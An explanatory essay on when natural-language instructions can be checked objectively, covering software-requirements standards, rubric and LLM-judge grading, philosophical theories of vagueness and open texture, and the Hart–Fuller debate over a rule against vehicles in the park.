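# Which natural-language instructions can be checked objectively, and where vagueness prevents it

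## What it means to check an instruction

An instruction is a sentence that tells a person or an AI system what to do or what to avoid. Checking it means looking at a response or an act and deciding whether it complied. Teachers, building inspectors and courts have always done this. Developers of language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a request, now have more output to check than people can read, and so they hand much of the checking to software. How well that works depends a good deal on the wording of the instruction. Compare four:

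- Answer in under 200 words.
- Cite only the supplied document.
- No vehicles in the park.
- Be constructive.

Anyone who can count can check the word limit. To check the citations, a person has to read both the document and the answer, but two careful readers will nearly always agree. The park rule clearly excludes lorries, but people who know exactly what a bicycle is may still disagree about whether the rule excludes bicycles. People disagree about "be constructive" in more cases, and those disagreements take longer to settle.

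A *criterion* is an instruction rewritten as a statement that a given response either meets or fails, such as "the answer has fewer than 200 words". A *rubric* is a list of criteria used together to grade one response. The criteria are often weighted, so citing an outside source might lose more points than running ten words over. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether the response meets a criterion. For the word limit, the grader can be a *programmatic check*, a short program that counts the words and returns pass or fail. No short program can recognise constructive feedback, so a developer may instead use an *LLM judge*, another language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets the criterion.

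In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) built rubrics of this kind for two applications in human resources. One of them turned notes on an employee into a formal performance review. A language model drafted yes-or-no questions from the application's standing instructions, with no 1-to-5 scales allowed, and specialists reviewed the drafts to make sure a grader could answer them. The finished rubric included both "Is the word count ≤ 200?" and "Does the output have a constructive tone?", so two of the four instructions above are close to what companies ask graders to decide.

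### The engineering definition

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, because a customer and a supplier need a way to settle whether the delivered program meets the contract. Std 830, the recommended practice for software requirements from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998), defines a requirement as verifiable if and only if some "finite cost-effective process" exists by which a person or a machine can check that the product meets it. The check has to end and be worth its cost, but it does not have to be automatic. For example, a person could time the program with a stopwatch.

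IEEE says that requirements such as "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen" cannot be verified, because nobody can define "good", "well" or "usually". Its example of a verifiable requirement is that a program produces its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. Similarly, a requirement for ease of use should not just say that a typist can perform some function, but should state the typist's grade and how many minutes the function may take after an hour of training.

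"Impossible to define" is too strong, as the timing example shows. "Usually" can be defined as something like "60% of the time", but somebody has to choose the number because the meaning of the word doesn't supply it.

The list also includes the requirement that a program "shall never enter an infinite loop", which has no unclear words. IEEE rejects it because testing for it is theoretically impossible. No general method can establish, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and watching a program run for an hour doesn't show what it will do in the next. An engineer may well be able to prove that a particular simple program meets the requirement. The standard's term "nonverifiable" therefore covers both words without a sharp boundary and facts without a test, and the remedy for one problem does not help with the other. Even the approved timing requirement has a little of the second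 problem. No finite number of fast runs can confirm "100% of the time", though a single slow run refutes it, so in practice the two parties must agree on how many runs are enough.

Whether an instruction is verifiable in the engineers' sense also depends on how much work the check takes. A grader can compare an answer with a ten-page document in minutes. If the document is a case file of 3,000 pages, the same comparison by hand may take more work than the answer is worth, and the instruction then stops being verifiable in this sense, although its meaning has not changed. An *objective criterion* is one on which competent graders with the same facts reach the same verdict because the criterion's meaning settles the case, regardless of how much work the check takes.

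IEEE adds that an ambiguous requirement is generally not verifiable, and it calls a specification unambiguous only if each requirement in it has a single interpretation. The word "ambiguous" can cover two different faults. "Send a biweekly report" shows *ambiguity*, because "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The writer can fix this by choosing one meaning and putting it in a glossary, as IEEE recommends. "Choose a hotel near the station" shows *vagueness*. "Near" has one meaning here but no sharp boundary, so some hotels are *borderline cases*, which the word neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. Defining "near" in a glossary as "a short distance away" would not fix this.

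IEEE (2011) replaced Std 830 with a joint international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. Its current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed in April 2025. The new standard still calls for requirements to be verifiable. *ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on finding requirements in documents automatically, uses the standard as its guide to requirements that are complete, unambiguous, singular and verifiable. It gives the model requirement that an invoice system shall display pending invoices in ascending order of due date, which anyone with access to the invoices can check.

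The newer standard also lists kinds of wording to avoid, including subjective language, ambiguous adverbs and adjectives, superlatives and loopholes. In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016) give the example of a sensor that must work with "sufficient accuracy", which no one can test until somebody says what is sufficient. Another example is the loophole "as far as possible", which can cause a dispute when the customer decides whether to accept the product. They built a tool that searches requirements for such wording. On average it found 82% of the instances, but only 59% of its warnings were correct, and both figures varied a lot from case to case. They also report that 97% of the warnings from an earlier tool by Gleich and colleagues were correct when judged against a standard drawn mostly from written guidelines, but only 34%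 were correct when judged against what experts had marked as ambiguous on their own reading. A list of suspect words is therefore useful for finding requirements to reread, but it is a poor measure of whether people will disagree about them. Some of the categories are also hard to tell apart. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) merges loopholes with open-ended terms because their definitions did not distinguish them.

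### Automatic, agreed and valid verdicts

When people call a check "objective", they may mean that a machine produces the verdict, that all competent graders would reach the same verdict, or that the verdict is *valid*, meaning it matches what the instruction requires. These properties often occur together, as they do for a word limit, but each can occur without the others.

A verdict can be automatic without being objective. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) discusses ComplexBench, a set of test tasks graded partly by programs and partly by an LLM judge. When the same judge graded the same outputs again with a different random seed, scores changed by up to 2%. The change is small, but the judge must have given some responses a yes in one run and a no in the other, and both verdicts cannot be right.

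Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are checking the right thing. If teachers judge whether an essay is "well researched" by counting the entries in its bibliography by hand, they will agree almost perfectly, but they will also pass a careless essay that lists many books its writer never read.

A verdict on whether someone followed an instruction can be valid without being automatic or shared. Suppose a manager tells her team to be constructive and then judges their comments herself. She knows what she wanted, so her verdict is about as valid as a verdict can be. But an equally competent colleague may judge some of the comments differently, and no program could make the judgment for her.

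The most common mistake in practice is to assume that a check is valid because it is objective and reproducible. Zhou and Shbita tested this assumption with IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that programs check, so its results have both properties. They scored a baseline that ignores every request and always outputs "AAA". It got 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. The individual checks were correct, since "AAA" does have fewer than 200 words. But a valid check of the word limit is not a valid check of the whole request, such as a summary in under 200 words. A reader who takes the total score as a measure of how well a model follows instructions is treating the first kind of check as if it were the second.

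Shergadwala found that LLM judges almost always repeated their verdicts on a word limit, but the word counts they gave as the reason changed from run to run. A "yes" based on a count of 185 words in one run and 192 in the next may be correct, but its repetition is not evidence that the judge counted the words.

### Format, meaning and taste

Shergadwala sorts instructions by whether they have a ground truth, a fact that makes the verdict true or false. *Objective* instructions have one. Some of these are *syntactic*, such as a word limit or a required file format, and a grader can check them on the surface of the text. Others are *semantic*, such as an instruction to cite only the supplied document, and the grader has to understand what the text says. *Subjective* instructions concern qualities such as tone and style, have no universal ground truth and leave room for interpretation. Shergadwala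 would use code wherever it can settle the check and LLM judges for the rest.

This is a sensible way to assign work, and it easily places three of the four opening instructions. The park rule does not fit. Whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" is not a matter of format, since the word's spelling doesn't settle it. Nor is it a matter of taste, because two people who disagree about the bicycle can give each other reasons (it has wheels and carries a rider, but it is quiet and harms nobody), and they will agree at once about the lorry. That leaves the semantic class, where a ground truth is supposed to exist. One does exist for the lorry, but it is doubtful that the meaning of the word contains an answer for the bicycle. New inventions may raise further doubts that no one foresaw when writing the rule, a possibility philosophers call *open texture*.

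Even Shergadwala's own sorting is not entirely consistent. The paper first groups the instruction to avoid absolute terms like "always" or "never" with the instruction to use the active voice, describing both as semantic constraints. The rubric then lists the active voice as objective and the absolute terms as subjective. Either label for the absolute terms is defensible. A program can find "always" and "never", but "terms like" leaves the list open, so somebody has to decide whether "invariably" and "every single time" count.

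The main problem with the division is that it puts each instruction in a single class, even though an instruction can be clear in some cases and unclear in others. Competent graders would all agree on some cases for each of the four instructions, but the wording leaves other cases open.

| Instruction | A settled case | An open case |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 120 words of plain prose | 198 words if "state-of-the-art" is one word, 201 if it is four |
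| Cite only the supplied document | A reference to a newspaper that the user never supplied | A line from a newspaper that the document itself quotes |
| No vehicles in the park | A delivery lorry | A bicycle |
| Be constructive | "This is worthless", and nothing more | An accurate list of faults with no suggestion for mending them |

"Be constructive" leaves more cases undecided than a word limit does, and those cases come up more often. Whether an answer meets a word limit can depend on how hyphenated words are counted, but very few answers fall within three words of the limit, and a developer who cares about those cases can quickly set a rule for hyphens. Feedback that is accurate but unhelpful is common, and the instruction doesn't settle whether it counts as constructive.

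### Unclear words and missing evidence

An instruction can also be clear but impossible to check from the response alone. For example, the instruction might be "If the customer bought the item within the last 30 days, offer a refund", and the response might offer none. That response is correct if the purchase was 45 days ago, but breaks the instruction if it was ten days ago. No grader who sees only the response can tell which. Shergadwala calls this "counterfactual blindness" and therefore excludes every *conditional instruction* (one of the form "if eligible, do X") from the tests.

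An instruction with a plain "if" is violated only when the condition holds and the action is missing. Under the rule "offer a refund if the customer bought within the last 30 days", a response that offers the refund passes whatever the date of purchase, so the grader needs the sales record only when the response doesn't offer one. But most people who write such a rule also mean that customers outside the 30 days get no refund, and on that reading the grader needs the record either way. The writer can remove this ambiguity by saying "if and only if".

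The reason for leaving out conditional instructions doesn't justify leaving out all of them. A grader who has the conversation can check "If the user writes in French, answer in French," because the conversation shows which language the user wrote in. The problem arises only when the grader can't find out whether the condition held. The ISO/IEC/IEEE engineering standard includes a similar criterion, defining a condition as a *measurable* attribute that indicates when a requirement applies. Instructions without an "if" can have the same problem. For example, nobody can check "cite only the supplied document" without the document.

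Graders hesitate or guess both when evidence is missing and when an instruction is vague, but the two problems need different fixes. In the refund example, the sales record settles the question. With "be constructive", the grader may have the whole text, know who wrote it and for whom, and still be unsure what counts as constructive. Some instructions have both problems. To check "If the caller was upset, apologise", graders need a recording of the call, and after listening to it they may still disagree about whether a curt, tired voice counts as upset.

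## Why a clear sentence can leave a case undecided

Drivers rarely have trouble understanding a "No parking" sign. They know they may drive past it and may not leave a car beside it all afternoon. But suppose a driver stops next to the sign for 90 seconds while a passenger collects a prescription. A traffic warden can watch and time the whole stop and still not know whether the driver parked.

The same sign can leave a warden undecided for several reasons. These need different remedies, so it helps to have a test for each.

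### Four sources of indecision

Some doubts come from ambiguity. A "No parking" sign at the entrance to a restaurant may forbid people to park there, or it may only tell guests that the restaurant has no car park. Asking the owner what the sign means is a test for ambiguity, because the owner can answer by picking one of two meanings that the words already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can't settle a vague word this way. In its example, a speaker can say whether by "child" she meant somebody's offspring or a young person. But she can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that isn't one of the word's meanings. If she announces that cut-off, people will take her to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose.

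The 90-second stop is an example of vagueness of degree. If the warden asks the official who ordered the sign whether 90 seconds counts, the official can answer, but will probably be deciding on the spot. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness in much this way in 1902. He called a statement vague when the speaker's unsettled habits of language make it uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible case as included. The test is to change only the length of the stop, one second at a time. If the cases at both ends are clear and no single second seems to change the answer, the word is vague about length.

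This test works only once the warden has the facts. The Stanford entry describes a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if the result is unclear, consult a chart of weight for height. The boy is an *absolute* borderline case only if no possible inquiry would settle the question. A warden who arrives too late to time the stop just lacks evidence, like the grader without the sales record in the refund example.

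Suppose a delivery robot stops at the kerb and waits for a customer to come out and collect a parcel. If the council put up the sign before anyone had thought of such robots, people had no habit of either calling this "parking" or refusing to, which makes it a case of open texture. The doubt is the same whether the robot waits for a minute or all night, so changing the length of the wait doesn't help to identify open texture. It is better to ask what people took for granted when they used the word, for example that anything standing at the kerb would be a vehicle with a driver who had decided to stop. If the doubt arises only because that assumption has failed, the source is open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) describes several well-known examples in this way, but doesn't claim that every example fits.

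Finally, what the sign forbids can depend on context. The same two words may cover one side of a street, the whole street or a private drive, depending on who put the sign up and where. One can test for this by looking for more facts about the sign while keeping the facts about the stop fixed. For example, the council may have a plan that shows to the nearest metre where the no-parking stretch ends, even though the question may seem to have no exact answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though people ask where it begins as if nobody could say. Someone who calls a question vague too early may give up on an inquiry that would have succeeded.

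Context doesn't remove vagueness, however. A height that is tall in one population may be short in another, but even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases. A warden who learns that the council put up the sign for the north kerb still has to decide about the 90 seconds. It makes sense to check the context and ask the writer about any ambiguity first, because doing so may settle those doubts without a new rule.

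### Waismann on open texture

The term "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1968), first published in 1945. Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied a statement's meaning to how people could verify it. He called open texture *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name.

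Waismann argued against the view that one can translate a statement about a physical object into statements about what an observer would see, hear and feel. If that were possible, the right list of observations would prove a statement such as "There is a cat next door". Waismann imagines going next door, seeing the cat, stroking it and making it purr. He then asks what we should say if the creature later grew gigantic or came back to life after dying. We might call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine which we should choose.

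His other main example is gold, which seems to be defined exactly by the spectrum of light it gives off. Suppose chemists found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but also emitted a new kind of radiation. Waismann argues that this might happen, and he thinks the possibility is enough to show that the definition isn't complete.

According to Waismann, it would not be enough for the chemists to add a sentence about radiation. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out his argument in two steps. We can't conclusively verify a statement about the world because the definitions of its words are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because any description of a thing leaves something out. People who define gold separate it from the alloys and other metals they know about, which is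 enough for their purposes, but they set no limits in other directions. A sentence about radiation would limit the concept in one more direction, but the people who wrote it would be no better able to foresee what might turn up next. Waismann says that no definition of such a concept can ensure that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry of doubt".

He makes an exception for logic and mathematics. A rule generates all the natural numbers, so no object can turn up that is neither clearly a natural number nor clearly not one. There may still be statements about numbers that nobody can check. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody can go through all the even numbers. But no even number is a borderline case of the conjecture. The engineers' requirement about infinite loops may likewise be impossible to check, even though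 it has no borderline cases.

Waismann also distinguishes open texture from vagueness. He calls a word vague if people actually use it "in a fluctuating way", as they do with "heap" and "pink". People use "gold" steadily, but doubts could still arise, so he describes open texture as something like the *possibility* of vagueness. He adds that "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." A council could settle the case of the 90-second stop by adding to its sign that a stop of two minutes or more counts as parking. A warden would still not know whether to count the robot. The council could add a rule about robots, but a few years later it might have to consider a drone hovering just above the kerb.

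The line between vagueness and open texture is less tidy than Waismann makes it. Shapiro and Roberts read him as making the more careful claim that a better definition can remove a typical case of vagueness "or at least" reduce it. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann was wrong to treat vagueness as fluctuating use and open texture as the possibility of vagueness. He traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, with whom Waismann had worked for years, and prefers Wittgenstein's version. The objection to fluctuating use seems right, since every warden in a town might hesitate over 90-second stops in the same way, year after year, and "parking" would still be vague. Ben-Yami also says that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat passage does mix them, because Waismann asks whether an observer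 can be certain that there is a cat next door, and that could be doubtful even if "cat" had a sharp meaning.

A different objection is that some words have a complete meaning, even if nobody knows all of it. On a view that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the ordinary samples. If so, chemists would discover, rather than decide, whether the radiating substance was gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, although biologists group them with oranges. Even if the objection is right about gold, it gives little help with a parking sign. Parking has no underlying nature comparable to gold's atomic number, so studying the robot more closely won't reveal whether it was parked.

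Shapiro and Roberts say that when a new case comes up, people can simply decide it, let the word have both a wider and a narrower use, or invent new terms. "Mother" once needed no explanation, but now that one woman can produce the egg and another can carry the child, people distinguish a biological mother from a gestational one. A warden can apply such a decision to the next robot. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later borrowed the term "open texture" for the language of legal rules, using it somewhat differently.

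### The sorites argument

Vagueness of degree causes a further problem, because it seems to let a person reason from true statements to a false one. Philosophers usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. It gets its name, the sorites, from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, because the original version asked how many grains make one. With stopping times, it goes like this:

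1. A stop of one second is not parking.
2. If a stop of one second is not parking, then a stop of two seconds is not parking.
3. If a stop of two seconds is not parking, then a stop of three seconds is not parking.
4. The premises continue in this way, one second at a time, up to 3,600 seconds.
5. Therefore, a stop of 3,600 seconds, which is an hour, is not parking.

The argument uses only one rule of logic, applied 3,599 times: from "A" and "if A, then B", conclude "B". If we write N(n) for "a stop of n seconds is not parking", we can shorten the premises to N(1) and the general statement that, for every n, if N(n) then N(n + 1). The argument also works backwards. An hour is parking, and taking away one second never makes the difference, so a stop of one second is parking.

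The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the conditions for a sorites argument. The argument needs a series of cases, ordered by a property that determines whether a vague word applies. Each case must differ only slightly from the next, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not at the other. Philosophers say that a vague word seems *tolerant*, meaning that such a small difference never seems to change whether the word applies.

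The general premise, that one more second never makes a difference, can't be right. The logician George Boolos noticed that one can see this without working through the whole series. The premise implies that if a one-second stop is not parking, neither is an hour-long stop, and nobody believes that. But the premise is also hard to deny. In ordinary logic, if it is false, there is some number n such that a stop of n seconds is not parking and a stop of n + 1 seconds is. Hardly anyone thinks "parking" has a boundary that exact.

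Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two of the founders of modern logic, avoided the problem by saying that logic doesn't apply to vague words. They regarded vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would not have. If they were right, a council would have to rewrite its parking signs before it could reason about them. Many later philosophers found this unsatisfactory, because people reason in ordinary language constantly, and usually well.

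Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives "Stand roughly here" as an instruction that may work without a sharp boundary. A photographer might say it while pointing at a spot on the floor. A person who stops within a step of the spot has obeyed, and a person who goes to the far wall has disobeyed. The photographer could draw a chalk line around the area, but as Wittgenstein notes, the line itself has a width. A thinner line would be more exact but would not improve the photograph.

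"No parking" works in much the same way for most drivers, who can obey it by avoiding doubtful cases. A warden can't always avoid them, because the driver chooses how long to stop and the warden must then decide whether to write a ticket. Wittgenstein's example shows that a vague instruction can be a good one, but it doesn't settle how a grader should judge a case near the edge.

### Three theories of a borderline case

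Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists epistemicism, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular theories of vagueness. They agree about the clear cases and give different accounts of the borderline ones. To compare them, suppose that every reasonable way of drawing the line for "parking" puts it somewhere from 30 to 300 seconds. The figures are only for illustration. Asked whether the driver parked, a grader who followed each theory would give these verdicts:

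| Theory | 10-second stop | 90-second stop | One-hour stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | No | Yes or no, but nobody can know which is correct | Yes |
| Supervaluationism | No | Undecided | Yes |
| Degree theory | 0 | About 0.22 | 1 |

#### Epistemicism

Epistemicists believe that the word has an exact boundary but that we can't find out where it is. For them, one of the 3,599 "if" premises in the sorites argument is false. *Vagueness* (Williamson, 1994) defends the view that there is a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, although we can't know which grain. On this view, there is also a second at which a stop becomes parking.

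Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose the boundary is at 118 seconds, and a warden judges that a 118-second stop was parking. The warden is right, but would probably have said the same about a 117-second stop and been wrong. The warden was right about 118 seconds by luck, so the judgment wasn't knowledge. Judging that an hour-long stop was parking carries no such risk, because a stop one second shorter is parking too.

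If this is correct, a grader should always answer yes or no. When two graders disagree about the 90-second stop, one of them is wrong, even though no evidence could show which one.

The obvious objection is that nothing seems capable of fixing the boundary at 118 seconds. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He compares it with the weather, which nobody can predict far ahead because it depends on so many small events. This explains why we would be ignorant of a boundary if there were one, but it is a weaker reason to believe in one, because people eventually see what the weather was, whereas nobody has ever seen the boundary of "parking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we couldn't recognise the correct rule for getting from use to boundaries even if we came across it,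 because we would already have to know the boundaries to check it.

Epistemicists also have an argument from betting. Suppose someone bets, separately for each second of the hour, that this is *not* the second at which the stop becomes parking. If they won every bet, the stop would never have become parking, but after an hour it clearly is parking, so they must have lost a bet. Supervaluationists can accept that there was a losing bet without accepting that any particular bet was the losing one.

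Asking someone to judge each case in turn may not reveal a stable boundary. A warden with a stopwatch who had to say "parked" or "not parked" after every second would have to switch at some point. But the philosopher Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that the switch also changes how the speaker judges the earlier cases. A warden who first says "parked" at 110 seconds would now be inclined to say it about 109 and 108 too, despite having just said the opposite. Critics reply that this describes the psychology of someone going through the series and doesn't solve the sorites paradox. But if Raffman is right about the psychology, a grader who switches at some point would not stand by that point as the boundary.

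#### Supervaluationism

Supervaluationists say that the meaning of "parking" doesn't settle whether the 90-second stop counts. They consider every *admissible sharpening* of the word, meaning any exact definition that gets the clear cases right. In the example, one sharpening counts a stop as parking from 30 seconds, another from 31, and so on up to 300. A statement is true if it is true on all of these, and false if it is false on all of them. The 10-second stop is not parking on any of them, and the hour-long stop is parking on all of them. The 90-second stop is parking on some sharpenings but not on others, so the grader should return "undecided".

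This gives an unusual answer to the sorites paradox. The premise "if a stop of 89 seconds is not parking, then a stop of 90 seconds is not parking" fails on only one sharpening, the one that draws the line at 90 seconds, so it is neither true nor false. The same is true of all 271 such premises between 29 and 300 seconds. Yet the general premise, that one more second never makes a difference, is false, because every sharpening has a second at which it fails.

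Supervaluationism also makes "there is a last second at which the stop is not yet parking" true, because it is true on every sharpening. That sounds like the sharp boundary supervaluationists wanted to avoid. They reply that it is true that some second is the last, but not true of any particular second that it is the last. Many people find this hard to accept, because a statement that something exists normally needs an example to make it true. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, grants that such results are counterintuitive but argues that it still does better overall than its rivals.

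Michael Tye objects that an ambiguous sentence isn't true just because it would be true on each of its meanings. Someone must specify which meaning is in use before the sentence is true or false. This may be a serious objection to a theory of truth, but it matters much less to a grader. If every admissible sharpening gives the verdict "parked", the warden can write the ticket without knowing which sharpening the council would have chosen.

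#### Degree theories

Degree theorists say that statements can be more or less true, on a scale from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "the driver parked" has the value 0 for stops of up to 30 seconds, then rises evenly to 1 at 300 seconds. A 90-second stop then gets 60/270, or about 0.22, and a 165-second stop gets 0.5.

In a common version of the theory, from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" statement's truth falls below 1 by the amount of truth lost from its first part to its second. Each extra second between 30 and 300 makes "this stop is not parking" less true by 1/270. Each "if" premise in that range is therefore about 0.996 true, which explains why all of them look acceptable. But the argument uses 270 of them, and the small losses add up to a fully false conclusion. Most degree theorists say that the sorites fails because these premises are not fully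 true. Kenton Machina defines a valid argument as one whose conclusion is at least as true as its least true premise, and the sorites is invalid by that definition.

A degree of truth is different from a probability, although both are numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose a sign reads "No parking near the bridge", and a stop is a borderline case of both "parking" and "near", with a value of 0.5 for each. On the usual degree theory, an "and" statement is as true as its less true part, so "the driver parked near the bridge" is 0.5 true. If the two values were probabilities of independent events, the probability of both would be 0.25. A grader who reports 0.5 therefore needs to say whether it is a degree of truth or a probability.

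A number could measure how often people apply a word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a model in which the threshold for calling a man "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm would be above the threshold about 84% of the time. That percentage has a clear source, but it describes how the threshold varies, not how true it is that the man is tall.

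The main objection to degree theories is that nothing seems to make 0.22 the right number for a 90-second stop rather than 0.25. The theory appears to replace one boundary that nobody believes in with a very large number of them. Mark Sainsbury writes, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply by analogy. Polygons with more and more sides are better and better models of a circle, even though a circle is not really a polygon. The exact numbers might be useful in the same way without being literally correct.

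This reply is reasonable for the length of a stop, but whether a driver has parked also depends on other things, such as whether the driver stayed in the car. There may be no answer to whether a driver who walked away for one minute was "more parked" than one who sat at the wheel for ten, but a grader using a single scale has to rank them anyway.

The theory also gives odd results for some combined statements. A warden who is unsure about the 165-second stop can safely say "either the driver parked or the driver didn't". The usual degree theory makes an "or" statement only as true as its truer part, so this one is true to degree 0.5. Supervaluationists more naturally count it as true, because it is true on every sharpening of "parked".

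### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The example assumed that the unclear cases begin at exactly 30 seconds. But the second at which a stop becomes a borderline case of parking is no easier to identify than the second at which it becomes parking. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. Similarly, nobody can say exactly when twilight, the borderline between day and night, begins.

This is a serious difficulty for a grader with the verdicts "yes", "no" and "undecided", because the third verdict leaves two boundaries to argue about instead of one. A degree theorist has the same trouble saying where the degree of truth first rises above 0. Epistemicists can treat the edge of the unclear region as one more boundary that nobody can find, so it adds no new difficulty for them.

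One reply is to accept that "admissible sharpening" is itself vague. Tye takes a similar approach in his own three-valued theory, where he describes borderline cases in vague language. This avoids claiming false precision, but a grader who follows it will sometimes be unsure whether to return "no" or "undecided". That is still an improvement if the verdicts lead to different actions, because two wardens who disagree about whether a case is a "no" or an "undecided" disagree less than two who disagree about whether to fine the driver.

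Other philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman points out that people don't talk about "borderline borderline cases". Its defenders answer that people also avoid saying "I know that I know that I know", which is confusing but still means something.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone *has* to call a case borderline. Raffman and Crispin Wright think it is always optional, and Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. One argument against them is that a pupil who thinks "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" has not learned what "-ish" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that people become less confident when they learn that a case is borderline. Someone who writes "judgment" doesn't become less sure of the spelling after learning that "judgement" is also allowed, but someone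 who says that a ferry is seaworthy and then learns that it is a borderline case ought to take the statement back. If that comparison is right, a warden who sees that the 90-second stop is borderline and still reports a confident "yes" is claiming to know too much. If Raffman and Wright are right, the warden has made no mistake, and neither has a colleague who watched the same stop and reported "undecided".

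## The rule against vehicles in the park

A warden who can't tell whether a driver parked may be able to leave the question undecided, but a judge usually has to rule on a case that someone has brought. Legal philosophers have therefore thought hard about what to do when the words of a rule don't settle a case. Since 1958 their standard example has been a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park.

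In a lecture at Harvard, the Oxford professor H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in the park. The *Harvard Law Review* printed the lecture in 1958 next to a reply by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. They were mainly arguing about whether law is separate from morality, but their disagreement about the park rule also matters for checking instructions. Hart thought the words of a rule are enough to decide some cases, while Fuller thought one always needs to know what the rule is for.

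### Hart's core and penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, says the rule plainly forbids a car, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argues that people can communicate with a general word only if it has some standard instances that nobody doubts. These make up the word's *core* of settled meaning. Around the core is a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which share only some features with the standard case. A bicycle, for example, has wheels but no engine. Hart adds that human invention keeps producing new such cases, so his penumbra includes Waismann's open texture as well as ordinary vagueness.

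In the penumbra, a judge can't reach a decision by logic alone. If no vehicle may enter the park and a toy car is a vehicle, it follows that the toy car may not enter, but the judge can't deduce whether a toy car is a vehicle. Somebody has to decide that and take responsibility for it. Hart thinks the decision can still be rational if the judge bases it on what the rule ought to achieve.

He also describes a judge who avoids the decision by inventing a test. The judge picks three features of an ordinary car: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself. Something counts as a vehicle only if it has all three, so an electric toy car is a vehicle, but a bicycle and an aeroplane are not. Any two judges who used this test would agree, but only because they shared it, and neither would have asked whether it made sense for a park. The teachers who judge an essay's research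 by counting the entries in its bibliography make the same mistake.

Hart was answering the legal realists, American critics who stressed how much discretion judges have. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart believed that many realists paid too much attention to difficult appeals and so underestimated how often the law is clear. One realist, Karl Llewellyn, had made a similar point in 1930, writing that lawsuits are about as typical of disputes as homicidal mania is of normal life. A developer who judges an instruction by the complaints about it can make the same mistake, because people seldom complain about the clear cases.

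Schauer suggests that some rules may have no core, so their wording may not settle any case. His examples include the American constitutional ban on "unreasonable" searches and a former Montana rule that required drivers to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. The speed rule does seem to have a core, since nobody would call it prudent to drive past a school at 150 miles an hour in fog. Even the instruction "be constructive" has a core, since "This is worthless" clearly breaks it.

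### Fuller's truck

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would say about a war memorial. Some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other residents think it would be an eyesore and point to the rule against vehicles. If trucks belong to the core of "vehicle", the rule seems to forbid the memorial, although the likely reasons for the rule don't apply to it.

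Fuller agrees that some cases are easy, but he explains them differently. The rule might exist to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot. A noisy car would defeat either purpose, so we know at once that it must stay out, without noticing that we have thought about purposes. This is similar to supervaluationism, with possible purposes in place of admissible sharpenings. A case is clear if the verdict is the same whichever purpose the rule has. A truck on a pedestal makes no noise and doesn't endanger people on foot, so neither purpose gives a reason to keep it out.

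Fuller gives another example, a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., who is sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but is arrested before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly thinks not. A device that measured sleep would give consistent results, but a judge who relied on it would decide both cases wrongly on Fuller's view, because only the passenger was asleep.

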